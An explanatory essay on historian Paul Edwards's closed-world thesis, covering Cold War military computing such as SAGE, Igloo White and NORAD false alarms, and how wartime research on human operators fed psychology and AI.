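# The closed-world thesis: Paul Edwards's Cold War history of computing and its reading of AI as a military fantasy of control

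## What is the closed-world thesis?

The closed-world thesis is the historian Paul N. Edwards's interpretation of the history of computing, set out in *The Closed World* (1996). It holds that Cold War projects for surveillance and military command in the United States did much to shape digital computers, artificial intelligence, and the psychology that treats the mind as an information processor. Edwards argues that computers also influenced the Cold War by making it seem feasible to monitor and manage a worldwide conflict from a control room. He reads films and novels about thinking machines as part of the same history. Fred Turner, a scholar of media and technology, later named the book as one of two from the 1990s that were among the most important studies of computing and culture.

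Edwards came to the subject from outside computer science. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a doctorate in History of Consciousness at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1988, and by then he had been publishing essays on military computing for three years. In *The Nation* in February 1985, he wrote about the plans of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and asked whether "intelligent weapons" were feasible. An essay with "The Closed World" in its title followed in 1988. Ronald Reagan was then building up the military and proposing a missile shield in space, and Edwards was not neutral. In Monea and Edwards's *An Archive for the Future* (2016), an interview, he said that nobody can talk about the military and computers without taking a position, and that this drove him to seek an empirical basis for every claim.

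Edwards later wrote a history of climate modeling, *A Vast Machine* (2010). According to his Stanford profile, he helped to direct the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which suggests an interest in large-scale catastrophe. In November 2025 Stanford's STS Program announced in its newsletter, *The Wire*, that he was retiring from Stanford to become Distinguished Professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

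### Containment, the bomb and the money

In February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the US embassy in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram. He argued that the United States could not cooperate with the Soviet Union and had to contain it, as *The Cold War*, a chapter of the textbook *The American Yawp*, recounts. On March 12, 1947, President Harry Truman announced $400 million in aid to Greece and Turkey and promised American support to peoples resisting subjugation from outside. The textbook describes this promise, known as the Truman Doctrine, as a cornerstone of containment, the policy of stopping Soviet expansion anywhere in the world.

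In *Eindämmung* (2012), a short restatement of his thesis in German, Edwards calls containment the central metaphor of the closed world because it evokes a container, a sealed space surrounded by American military power. The territory to be defended soon had no limits. General Douglas MacArthur told the Senate in 1951, after Truman had relieved him of command in the Korean War, that he wanted to defend every place and that the country had the capacity to do it. Edwards named the first chapter of *The Closed World* after the remark.

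Nuclear weapons also limited what officers could learn from experience. After the Soviet Union tested its own atomic weapon in 1949, winning a nuclear war promised almost nothing, and nobody could rehearse one realistically. Planners turned to games, statistical analyses and computer models that rested on assumptions and hypothetical rules of engagement. "There was nothing else to do but simulate, predict, and theorize," Edwards writes, in a line Stephen Talbott (1997) quoted in his review of the book for his newsletter *NetFuture*. A country that dared not fight a nuclear war could still write a scenario in which it won, and Edwards argues that such simulations came to matter more than the unusable weapons themselves.

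The armed forces also paid for most of the machines. During the Second World War the War Department directly financed nearly all American computer research. Its first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, was meant to calculate ballistics tables, but the builders finished it only after the war, and its first job was a large set of equations for the hydrogen bomb. The government remained the main funder after the war. Edwards cites the economist Kenneth Flamm's estimates that in 1950 the government spent $15 to 20 million on computer research and development and industry spent less than $5 million, which puts the government's share at three-quarters or more. Industry's own spending then rose, but between 1949 and 1959 the big equipment makers (IBM, General Electric, Bell Telephone, Sperry Rand, Raytheon and RCA) still got an average of 59 percent of their research funding from the government,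 most of it from military budgets.

These figures show who paid, but not that the sponsors decided what a computer would be, since a sponsor can provide money and leave the design to the engineers. Edwards's case for military influence on the design rests more on timing. Nearly all the computers that existed before 1952 were one-off prototypes with severe limitations, and their possible users had not yet agreed on what such a machine was for or what it should look like. The armed forces brought practical needs and a great deal of money before those questions were settled.

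### Tools and metaphors

Edwards's central claim is that historians can understand computers as tools only if they also study their history as metaphors. As tools, computers were used for air defense, satellite surveillance, missile guidance, and data analysis. Edwards's examples of the metaphors in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), an essay that condenses much of the book, are the "giant brains" of the popular press and the computer as a standard of precision and as evidence of omnipotence. These metaphors affect how people use computers. For example, a general who thinks of a computer as a fast clerk will have it calculate ballistics tables, while one who thinks of it as a watchman will want it connected to radars.

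One half of the thesis is that Cold War politics shaped computers. In the book's words, as quoted by Talbott, those politics "became embedded in the machines—even, at times, in their technical design." Edwards gives the example of Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1940s, engineers who needed to control a moving process used analog devices, which they understood well, and most people in the field thought of digital machines as giant calculators. Whirlwind's team had begun with a flight simulator for the Navy, so they needed a computer that could keep pace with events. When the Navy lost patience with the cost, the team found a new military purpose in air defense, and Whirlwind became the prototype for SAGE, the computerized air-defense system that the Air Force put into service from 1958. Real-time digital computing thus owed its early growth to a particular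 military job. Edwards's claim is about why people developed it then, although somebody might well have developed it for another reason.

The other half of the thesis is that computers shaped Cold War politics. A government's promise to defend every place is believable only if it has sensors, communications and some way of combining their reports. Edwards argues that computers met the last need and so made the policy seem technically feasible. He sometimes makes a stronger claim, that computers "created the technological possibility of Cold War." The dates do not support this, because Truman announced his doctrine eleven years before the first SAGE sector went into operation. Computers could have extended containment and kept it credible, but they could not have started it. Edwards's more careful wording, that the machines "helped make possible" Cold War politics, is consistent with the dates.

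Edwards uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, machines, institutions and practices that presented the globe as something to watch and control by computer. Talbott opened his review with the rule that one should never read a book that uses the word "discourse" more than once on a page, then said that anyone who had followed the rule here had made a grievous mistake. Edwards uses the word more broadly than its everyday sense of talk. He follows Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who wrote about prisons and sexuality as systems of knowledge and power, and insists that the discourses he describes are "not purely intellectual or linguistic phenomena." Closed-world discourse therefore includes MacArthur's testimony, the radar console, the operator's training and the contract with IBM.

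A historian who groups speeches, consoles and contracts under one broad term still needs evidence that they influenced one another, and the term can come to substitute for that evidence. Edwards seems aware of this risk. In a discussion of method with Monea, he described following citations backward from recent publications to find where an idea began, and he criticized colleagues who attribute a belief to "many" Victorians on the basis of two or three newspaper articles. He also objected to scholars in the early 1990s who thought they had debunked a scientific idea once they had shown that it was "socially constructed." Some of them supposed that science could have gone in a wholly different direction, which Edwards thought was sometimes true but much more often false.

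### Shakespeare's castle and the Cold War globe

Edwards borrowed the term "closed world" from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it in 1968 for one of the main dramatic spaces in Shakespeare's plays. A closed-world play is set in one place, such as a walled city or the inside of a castle, and its action centers on attempts to break in or get out. Its typical event is a siege. The deeper conflict is psychological, because the characters have nowhere else to go and must face the power of reason and social convention. In a tragedy such as *Hamlet*, that confrontation leads to self-destruction.

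In Edwards's scheme, the opposite of a closed world is what the critic Northrop Frye called the green world, an unbounded natural setting such as a forest or meadow. There, magic and strange natural events interfere with human plans, and the limits of law and rationality give way. Edwards's example is *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. He adds that a green world has its own logic, so not just anything can happen there.

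Edwards applied this idea from drama to politics. He defines a closed world as a "radically bounded scene of conflict," a space with no frontier or outside, in which every thought, word and action refers back to one central struggle. He argues that the Cold War world fits this definition because Americans came to see the whole planet as the site of a single struggle between capitalism and communism. Space travel offered the only imaginable way out, and even that was partly an illusion. In a passage that Talbott quotes, Edwards points out that despite the space program's frontier rhetoric, most satellites and spaceships were "sent up only to look down."

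Edwards distinguishes three senses in which this world was closed:

- The communist bloc was a closed society, repressive and secretive, and the open space of capitalism and democracy surrounded it. The architects of containment had this sense in mind.
- The capitalist bloc needed an enclosure of its own against Soviet attack. France's Maginot Line had failed disastrously in 1940, but the wish for an impenetrable shield outlived it.
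- The globe as a whole was closed, because the struggle went on everywhere at once. Every war in the Third World stood in for the larger one, and so did the hunt for subversives in American government, science and film.

The senses are not sharply separated. When summarizing the scheme in the 2016 interview, Monea put the fear of domestic spies under the enclosure of the capitalist bloc, while Edwards's essay puts it under the globe. The essay also matches each sense to a computer system: SAGE surrounded the United States with a radar fence, a control system for the Strategic Air Command stood ready to direct bombers into Soviet territory, and a worldwide command network was meant to manage conflict anywhere. The "closed-world assumption" of logic programming, the rule that a program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, is an unrelated idea.

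### The computer as a mind

Closed-world discourse concerns the computer as an instrument of analysis and control. Edwards pairs it with cyborg discourse, a way of speaking and working that treats minds and computers as the same kind of information-processing thing. Cyborg discourse includes cognitive science, artificial intelligence and the hackers who described their own minds as programs. Edwards finds an early statement of it in a 1950 paper on machine intelligence by Alan Turing, the mathematician who devised the theory of digital computation. The paper is famous for its imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed answers. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century language and opinion would have changed enough that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Edwards thinks this prediction was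 more profound than the game, and that it came true.

Edwards took the word "cyborg," for a being that is part organism and part machine, from the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway. Her *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) described the relation between organism and machine in Western science and politics as a "border war," and argued for taking pleasure in the confusion of the boundary and responsibility for how people draw it. The next year Edwards published an essay on the politics of artificial intelligence called "Border Wars." He shared Haraway's interest in the blurred boundary but wrote more about weapons. In his account, the boundary blurred largely because the armed forces wanted to automate tasks at which people make mistakes, and to fit people into combat machinery where they could not automate.

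That military origin is one link between Edwards's two discourses, and a similarity of form is another. Early artificial intelligence programs often worked in microworlds, small simulated domains in which the programmer had specified every object and rule. Edwards sees them as smaller versions of the bounded space that the control room presented. Talbott quotes him as writing that artificial intelligence "constructed minds as miniature closed worlds." Talbott summarizes the connection by describing cyborg discourse as the means of adapting human beings to the closed world.

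Edwards illustrates the connection with a scene from the Gulf War of 1991. At a press conference, General Norman Schwarzkopf played videotapes from laser-guided bombs as they fell on buildings in Baghdad, and television viewers around the world watched through the weapon's camera until the screen went white. They shared the machine's point of view but had no power over what it did. The example is vivid, but it shows only that the two ways of thinking could appear together in one broadcast. Archival evidence is needed to determine whether one historically produced the other.

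### Four claims

Edwards presents all this as one story, but the chapters of *The Closed World* make quite different kinds of claims, and one could be wrong without making the others wrong.

In the chapters on SAGE, nuclear strategy and the electronic battlefield of the Vietnam War, Edwards argues that command systems delivered an image of control much more reliably than actual control. He opens the book with Igloo White, the computer-directed bombing of supply routes in Laos, and calls the closed world a "leaky container" that always needed another patch. He has kept to this view since, and when he talked with Monea about the National Security Agency, he spoke of "the fantasy of global control and surveillance." Testing the claim requires looking at how the systems performed and why officials kept paying for them when they performed badly.

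In two chapters on wartime laboratories, Edwards claims that psychologists came to describe people as information processors largely because military research had them study people as components of weapons and communication circuits. He followed citations to George Miller and the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard. The obvious rival explanation is that psychologists would have compared people to computers once computers existed, no matter who funded their work.

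Edwards argues that artificial intelligence's idea of a mind, a formal model working inside a domain with fixed rules, reproduced the closed world of the field's military sponsors. This claim needs more evidence than a claim about funding. Limited computing power would have forced any programmer to work on small problems, so a resemblance between a microworld and a war room may have a technical cause.

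The last claim is about fiction. "Theories, beliefs, and fictions about mind, intelligence, and selfhood are political constructs," Edwards writes, and he applies this to stories of intelligent military computers and killer machines, including *The Terminator*. He means that such stories reflect a history of new forms of warfare, militarism and global capitalism, and that they helped people imagine themselves and their machines in terms of that history. The claim leaves open whether a real machine could do what the machines in the stories do.

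## What did SAGE and later command systems do, and did they give control?

Edwards bases his claim about the image of control mainly on three cases: SAGE, Igloo White, and the computers used to detect a missile attack on North America.

### From flight simulator to air defense

The Whirlwind project began in late 1944, when a Navy office started paying a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design the control unit for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, the engineer who led the team, gave up his analog design in the summer of 1946 and set out to build a general-purpose digital computer, with flight simulation as one use among many. Edwards writes that the Navy still wanted a simulator and went on designing the cockpit.

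By 1948 military budgets were shrinking, and the Office of Naval Research, Forrester's main sponsor, was threatening to withdraw. His team hurriedly wrote a fifteen-year, $2 billion plan for military computing that covered air traffic control, air defense, communications, logistics and nearly every other large military activity. The project no longer included the simulator. The engineers were looking for a military reason to continue almost a year before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

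The Air Force did not yet want what they were offering. In August 1947 one of its panels had concluded that defending the continent from the air would cost too much and would distract the country from its offensive forces, as the Maginot Line had distracted France. Air Force planners meant to destroy Soviet bombers by striking first if an attack seemed imminent. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, General Hoyt Vandenberg, who commanded the Air Force, told the other service chiefs that air defense now deserved the urgency of the wartime project that had built the bomb. In December the Air Force set up a committee under George Valley, an MIT professor, who quickly saw that the problem was largely one of computation, because somebody had to turn the reports of many radars into positions and speeds. A month later he heard about Whirlwind. A Defense Department review had just estimated that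 finishing it would take about 27 percent of the department's budget for computer programs, which the reviewers thought unjustifiable without a more urgent use. Valley's first impression of the machine was poor, but he had a blank check from the Air Force, and he called Forrester.

According to MITRE, the nonprofit company that MIT later spun off to continue the engineering, the team showed in September 1950 that a computer could work with radar data. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory for the project in July 1951. Flight tests of an experimental network on Cape Cod ran two afternoons a week from October 1953 to June 1954. The Air Force issued its operational plan for SAGE in March 1955.

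Edwards uses this history to show that engineers and officers shaped each other's aims. Forrester's team directed a general-purpose machine toward problems that officers had or could be persuaded they had. The Air Force took on the continental defense that its own panel had rejected. Its requirements also affected the machine, since an air-defense system, unlike a simulator, cannot stop for repairs. Forrester invented magnetic-core memory to make Whirlwind more reliable, and the team installed the first bank in August 1953.

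Ten years after engineers had to persuade the Air Force that a central computer was useful, the Air Force was defending it against engineers. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, described the dispute in a series of online posts beginning with Earnest (1989), *SAGE-BOMARC risks*. The Air Force asked his group to study the F-109, a proposed long-range fighter whose radar could find bombers without guidance from a computer on the ground. The group recommended spreading the fighters among many airfields so that they could keep fighting after an enemy had destroyed the SAGE centers. The Air Force, which had expected SAGE's designers to reject the plane, had a colonel write a refutation and insisted that anyone who asked for the report receive both. The Air Force never built the F-109 in quantity.

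### Inside a direction center

The Air Force divided the country into sectors and gave each a direction center. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped design SAGE, call the Boston sector typical in *Sage*, their account of the system. The sector stretched from Maine to Connecticut and from New York to a point hundreds of miles out at sea. Its center stood at Stewart Air Force Base in New York. A center was a windowless four-story building with concrete walls about six feet thick and its own power plant. Two identical IBM computers filled the second floor, each weighing 270 tons and containing almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked upstairs.

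An interception went through these steps:

1. Radars on land, on ships, on aircraft and on platforms in the sea picked up an airplane. The land radars sent their data to the center in digital form over telephone lines, at 1,300 pulses a second. Flight plans, weather reports and the status of weapons came in by teletype and telephone.
2. The computer converted the reports to a single map and calculated where each aircraft was and how fast it was moving. Its program had 75,000 instructions. It ran each routine at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds.
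3. Operators watched the tracks on 19-inch screens, which the computer refreshed every two and a half seconds. An operator could point a light gun, a sensor with a pistol grip and trigger, at a blip and assign it an identification number. People decided whether an aircraft was friendly and whether to attack it.
4. To send a fighter, an operator "shot" the target on the screen. The computer worked out an interception course and transmitted it by radio to the fighter, which flew itself close to the target unless the pilot overrode it. SAGE could also guide BOMARC, a pilotless missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

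One of the two computers did this work while the other stood by or underwent maintenance or repair. The active machine sent the standby its changes several times a minute, so the standby could take over within seconds. Everett and colleagues explain that without those updates, switching machines would have erased the whole picture of the sky, which would have been as bad as losing both computers.

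Much of this worked in peacetime. A fighter pilot in *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of letters that the computer enthusiast Ed Thelen put online, remembered weaving back and forth after the steering dot on his display in an early test. The programmers had not allowed for an aircraft's turning circle, so he overshot each turn by six to eight miles, then overshot the computer's correction too. They fixed the fault, and after the Air Force replaced the first radio link with a better one, pilots and controllers hardly needed to speak. SAGE did let controllers direct friendly fighters effectively, whatever it could have done against an enemy.

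SAGE fell behind schedule and went over budget. According to the historian Volmar's 2019 dissertation on the organization of air defense, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, the Air Force planned in December 1955 to have 46 direction centers by 1961 for $1.161 billion. It opened the first in 1958 and built 22. By 1962 SAGE was costing $2 billion a year. Volmar reports an estimate of $11 billion for the whole program, and Edwards gives a range of $5 to 12 billion. Their accounts of the rollout also differ. Edwards has 23 sectors in full operation by 1961, while Volmar has a center in Ontario opening only in 1963, after five others had closed. By then the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The last six centers closed in 1983.

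### How many bombers would get through?

Experts in the late 1940s thought that even the best air defense could stop no more than 30 percent of attacking aircraft. That might have been worthwhile against conventional bombing, because an enemy who loses 30 percent of his aircraft on every raid soon runs out, but a nuclear attacker needs only one raid. If the defense stopped 30 of 100 bombers carrying one atomic bomb each, the other 70 would deliver more than the 50 atomic bombs that an American war plan of 1946 had set aside for Soviet cities. Edwards observes that even stopping 90 percent, which would let ten bombers through, would have been unacceptable.

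Protecting every city takes a much higher interception rate. Suppose the defense has the same independent chance *p* of stopping each bomber. The chance of stopping all 100 is then *p*¹⁰⁰. At 99 percent per bomber, that is about 37 percent, so at least one bomb is more likely than not to fall. For even odds of losing no city, the defense would need about a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each bomber.

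A defense that lets ten bombs through instead of 70 could still save millions of people and might deter an enemy. Earnest himself conceded that SAGE might have deterred somebody. But a 90 percent interception rate would not easily have reassured the public, and there are good reasons to think the real rate would have been far lower.

Jamming was SAGE's most serious problem. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. "Les" Earnest* (2013), Earnest recalled that soon after he arrived he asked his officemate, who was working on radar data, what they did about bombers that jammed radar. A jammer could produce hundreds of false returns from one direction. Earnest wrote elsewhere that this would have destroyed the range information, which the tracking programs needed to work. Later fixes helped somewhat. *Effectiveness Controversy*, a page on Thelen's site, complains that Earnest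 was never specific about this. But it concedes that he may have a point, because the radar sites fed the computer through an automatic device, while a trained person at a radar screen could have worked around some of the jamming.

The exercises did little to settle the question. Gary Odle, who controlled fighters at the SAGE center in Duluth, Minnesota, in the 1970s, wrote to Thelen that the mock attackers always came in high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage. The controllers "killed" about 99 percent of them and commanders praised the result, but Odle concluded that the exercises were a sham. Joe Romito, who served with an Army missile brigade near San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, described a tougher annual exercise in which American bombers used their full jamming equipment. He seemed to recall that the missile units typically stopped a third of the aircraft at best. Both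 accounts are decades-old memories, and Romito's concerns the Army's own missiles. Still, his estimate is close to the 30 percent that experts had expected twenty years before.

MIT had recommended putting the SAGE centers underground, away from cities and bases, but the Air Force built them above ground. Many were on bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the nuclear bombers and would have been among the first targets. Edwards thinks this allows only one strategic conclusion, that SAC did not need SAGE's protection because it intended to strike first. Earnest says the sites were chosen because SAC bases had better officers' clubs. Frank Mertely, who helped plan the installation in 1954, denied this in a letter to Thelen. He wrote that the planners had tried to avoid major targets, and that several sites became SAC bases only when the bombers dispersed a few years later. Thelen's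 list of locations includes several that fit Mertely's description, such as Fort Lee in Virginia and Topsham in Maine. Because there are three possible explanations, the siting is weak evidence for a plan to strike first, though the Air Force's documents on early use of the bomb are good evidence for one.

### Command systems multiply

The Air Force copied SAGE despite these doubts. By Edwards's count, it was the model for at least 25 other large projects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, including the SAC control system and the later worldwide network. Earnest says SAGE was copied because it looked good. Generals and members of Congress visited dim rooms full of glowing screens, each with a light gun and a built-in electric cigar lighter, and thought this was the right kind of place to run a war. The specifications for the new systems generally set no measurable performance standards. The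 Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, took on command and control in 1961 and hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it.

Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* gives Earnest's account of one successor to SAGE, an intelligence database at SAC headquarters. By the time clerks had punched, checked and loaded a report, it was about three days old, and much of the information was useful for only a few hours. Officers kept using paper and grease pencils. The general in charge ordered every watch officer to submit at least two queries per shift. Some months later, Earnest's group checked the logs and found exactly twice as many queries as shifts.

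During the Vietnam War, the Air Force used the same kind of control room for Igloo White, which it ran from a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand from 1967 to 1972. The aim was to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. Aircrews and ground teams scattered thousands of sensors along the trail. The sensors were disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings, and they responded to engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine. A signal appeared on a screen in Thailand as a white "worm" moving across a map grid. The center's computers calculated its direction and speed and radioed the coordinates to F-4 jets, whose own computers flew them to the right square of the map, the "box." The center could also release the bombs. According to Edwards, the sequence normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

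The Air Force said that the operation had destroyed over 35,000 trucks, each carrying about 10,000 pounds of supplies, or about 175,000 tons in total. A 1971 Senate report found that the truck kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance planes that flew over by day rarely found the wrecks. The guerrillas had learned to set off the sensors with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, which led the jets to bomb empty jungle. The center counted kills from the same sensor data that had guided the bombs, so its counts could not show when the sensors had been fooled.

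Igloo White cost nearly $1 billion a year for more than four years. Even if every claim of a destroyed truck was true, that comes to over $110,000 per truck. The United States also lost 300 to 400 aircraft, and the bombing created 13,000 civilian refugees. In 1972 the communists still mounted a large offensive in South Vietnam with tanks and artillery. Edwards treats the offensive as proof of failure, which goes a little too far, because nobody knows how large it would have been without the bombing. But the Air Force could not show that the operation had achieved anything close to the results it announced. Later critics of drones have seen Igloo White as a forerunner.

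### False alarms

The missile warning system posed the opposite problem. Its operators had to avoid believing in an attack that was not happening.

Earnest had come across an early version of this danger in BOMARC. Two telephone lines carried launch commands to each missile site, and if the first failed, a switch moved to the second. If both failed, the equipment stayed connected to the dead line and amplified its noise into a stream of random bits. His group calculated that this stream would produce something like a "fire" command in a little over two minutes on average. The missile would then rise into launch position, but would almost certainly abort for lack of guidance commands. A couple of weeks after Earnest's report came out, both lines went dead at a site in Maryland, and a missile rose into launch position and then aborted.

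By the late 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was combining satellite detections of a rocket's heat with radar tracking of the rocket itself, so officers could check one against the other. They still had to interpret the data constantly. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 occasions in eighteen months, nearly two a week, when officers conferred about a detection that might have threatened North America. Four times they moved up to the second level, a "threat assessment conference," which brought in senior commanders. They never reached the third level, which would have brought in the president.

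One of the four began shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and elsewhere showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion because attack-simulation software used to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which reached the White House with a National Security Council aide's cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed in under a minute that the satellites and radars, which also reported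 to them directly, showed no attack, and in under six minutes they had ruled the warning false.

Accounts differ about how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), who writes on arms control, says bomber and missile forces were on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the command's records at hand, but he had reason to calm the president. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives an account between these two, in which missile crews received a preliminary warning.

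The next serious false alarms began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, when a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines and called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings recurred, and SAC again ordered crews to start their engines.

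The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Until then, NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending. Engineers added one and changed the format of the test message. Hart and Goldwater were reassured. They wrote that "even though we are dependent on computers," people were not controlled by them, and that the country had not been close to war.

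The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him it was a mistake. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that. But the November alarm began later in the morning, so Kimball's date of June 3, 1980, fits the time of the calls better. The number 2,200 also looks like the result of a chip fault that turned zeros into twos. Gates may have combined the two alarms.

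### Two forces in one system

Edwards saw the danger in the connection between the two sides. Each superpower had sensors trained on the other's forces and computers that analyzed the data almost at once. In a passage that Talbott quotes, Edwards describes the result as "the integration of the two opposing nuclear forces into a single, tightly coupled system." Engineers call a system tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little time to notice a mistake. A false alarm in Colorado, caused by a faulty chip, could lead SAC to start its engines. Soviet sensors might detect that, and Soviet commanders might raise their own alert. American sensors would then pick up real preparations for war.

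There was very little time to check a warning. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile took less. According to Gates, Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. Ruling out an attack during the 1979 false alarm had taken nearly six minutes. When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction, an unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

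Still, nobody has shown that the loop ever closed in these incidents. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter five days after the November alarm, and his intelligence services may have learned of it only from American newspapers. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument, the same errors might have led officers to launch bombers if they had happened during a political crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test.

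The alarms partly support Edwards, because computers did not control the situation and officials who had promised reliability ended up reassuring the president about "human safeguards." But they also complicate his account. People in the command posts could compare one display with another that drew on different data, so they distrusted it and were not trapped inside the world on their screens. Nobody in the Igloo White center could make that comparison.

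### Whose illusion?

Edwards concludes that the automatic control SAGE promised "was then, and remains today, largely an illusion." He reasons that people can write formal procedures only for the situations they have thought of. When something else comes up, such as a jammer, a bag of urine or the turning circle of a fighter, somebody patches the system, and the patched system has new gaps. This is what he means by a "leaky container." But engineers improve most things by repeated patching, and the pilots' radio link became good that way. Edwards's argument is strongest where nobody could practice against the real opponent, because the gaps would show only in a war.

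Edwards adds that SAGE still worked in two other senses. It supported the new computer industry, bringing IBM about $500 million in the 1950s and experience that helped make the company the world leader in computers. It also worked as ideology by giving people the impression of an active defense, which relieved their sense of helplessness about nuclear war. The evidence for the industrial benefit is solid. For the ideological effect, Edwards points to the return of the same vision in Reagan's missile shield, which shows that the idea appealed to politicians but not that SAGE made anybody in the 1950s feel safer.

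Other historians have cared more about what the engineers achieved. Thomas Hughes, who studied large technological systems, granted in *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998) that critics would dwell on SAGE's inadequacy against bombers and missiles, but he called it a very influential learning experience. He compared it to the Erie Canal, which served as the leading engineering school of its day, and traced American Airlines' reservation system and air traffic control computers back to SAGE. Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith wrote the fullest history of the machine, *From Whirlwind to MITRE* (2000), and credit the project with teaching American industry to build large real-time systems. They had begun the work in 1967 for MITRE itself. Volmar thinks they wrote in good faith, but that their story is largely the one the engineers told about themselves.

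Volmar's objection applies to Edwards too. The Air Force did not buy SAGE to train programmers or found an industry, and nobody could have predicted those results in 1950, so they cannot explain the purchase or show that the system did its job. When Edwards says that SAGE worked as industrial policy, he repeats the engineers' defense. Volmar thinks that the general critique "still holds," but he also finds that Edwards confuses SAGE with its computer and misdescribes the later command systems.

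Volmar himself explains SAGE with the garbage-can model from organizational sociology, in which problems, solutions and people with influence move through an organization separately, and a decision happens when some of them meet. Afterwards the participants say they started with a problem and looked for a solution. An analyst who interviewed SAGE personnel in 1963 kept hearing that "SAGE was designed backward," because the computer had needed a use when air defense happened to need help. Volmar therefore calls SAGE a nonrational outcome of a bureaucracy too complex for its members to understand, rather than a rational response to Soviet bombers or the product of an irrational enthusiasm for technology or a political cause. He thinks "success" and "failure" are the wrong words for it.

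The Whirlwind story fits this account well, since Forrester had his solution before the Air Force acknowledged the problem. It also fits Edwards's claim that engineers and officers changed each other's minds. The two historians disagree about what held the enterprise together. Edwards credits a shared vision of a world that could be watched and controlled from a single room. Volmar found rival laboratories in Massachusetts and New York, an Air Defense Command whose officers the MIT group neglected, and project offices that designed each system in near isolation.

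The budgets are of some help in choosing between these explanations. If SAGE had mattered mainly as reassurance, officials should have kept it going as long as the public was frightened. Instead the Air Force began deleting sites in 1958, and the defense secretary started closing centers in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, because the threat had moved to missiles and the cost was enormous. But the government kept paying for other command systems, and by one count that Volmar cites, it spent $921 billion in 1996 dollars on nuclear command and control during the Cold War. Earnest thought this happened because contractors profited from failures and the officials who had started a project had usually moved on before it failed. Volmar thinks the spending satisfied a need to be seen to act, which is close to what Edwards means by ideology. But a shared vision should have produced systems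 that fitted together. Although officials were calling all of them "command and control" by 1960, Volmar writes that many looked "more different than they did alike."

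## How did wartime research on human operators feed psychology and AI?

SAGE left people to judge whether an aircraft was hostile, so its designers had to allow for the operators' speed and accuracy. Weapons designers had faced this problem since the start of the Second World War, when they found that excellent machinery could miss its target because of its operator. Edwards calls that person the "machine in the middle." He bases his claim about psychology on the wartime laboratories that studied gunners and radio operators.

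### The operator as a component

Early in the war, an anti-aircraft crew followed a plane through telescopes and turned handwheels to keep the cross-hairs on it. The wheels fed a director, a mechanical computer that estimated where the plane would be when a shell arrived. The director calculated the plane's speed from its changes of position, so if an operator jerked a wheel, it got the speed wrong and the gun aimed at the wrong place.

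In May 1941, after visiting the Army's anti-aircraft research sites, the engineer Harold Hazen wrote that designers should study "the human being as a servo." A servo, or servomechanism, is a device that continually compares its position with a target position and corrects the difference. Mindell (1996) shows in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, that a research program followed.

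A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked the idea out for tracking. The operator's eye and brain detect the gap between the telescope's aim and the plane, the muscles amplify the signal, and the handwheel closes the gap. This is negative feedback, which Bell's engineers already used to steady telephone amplifiers, and like an amplifier, the loop can start to oscillate. If a plane seems to weave left and right once a second and the operator takes half a second to react, the plane has moved right by the time he turns the wheel left, so he makes the error bigger. Ferrell could analyze when such a loop would start to oscillate, treating the person as one more component.

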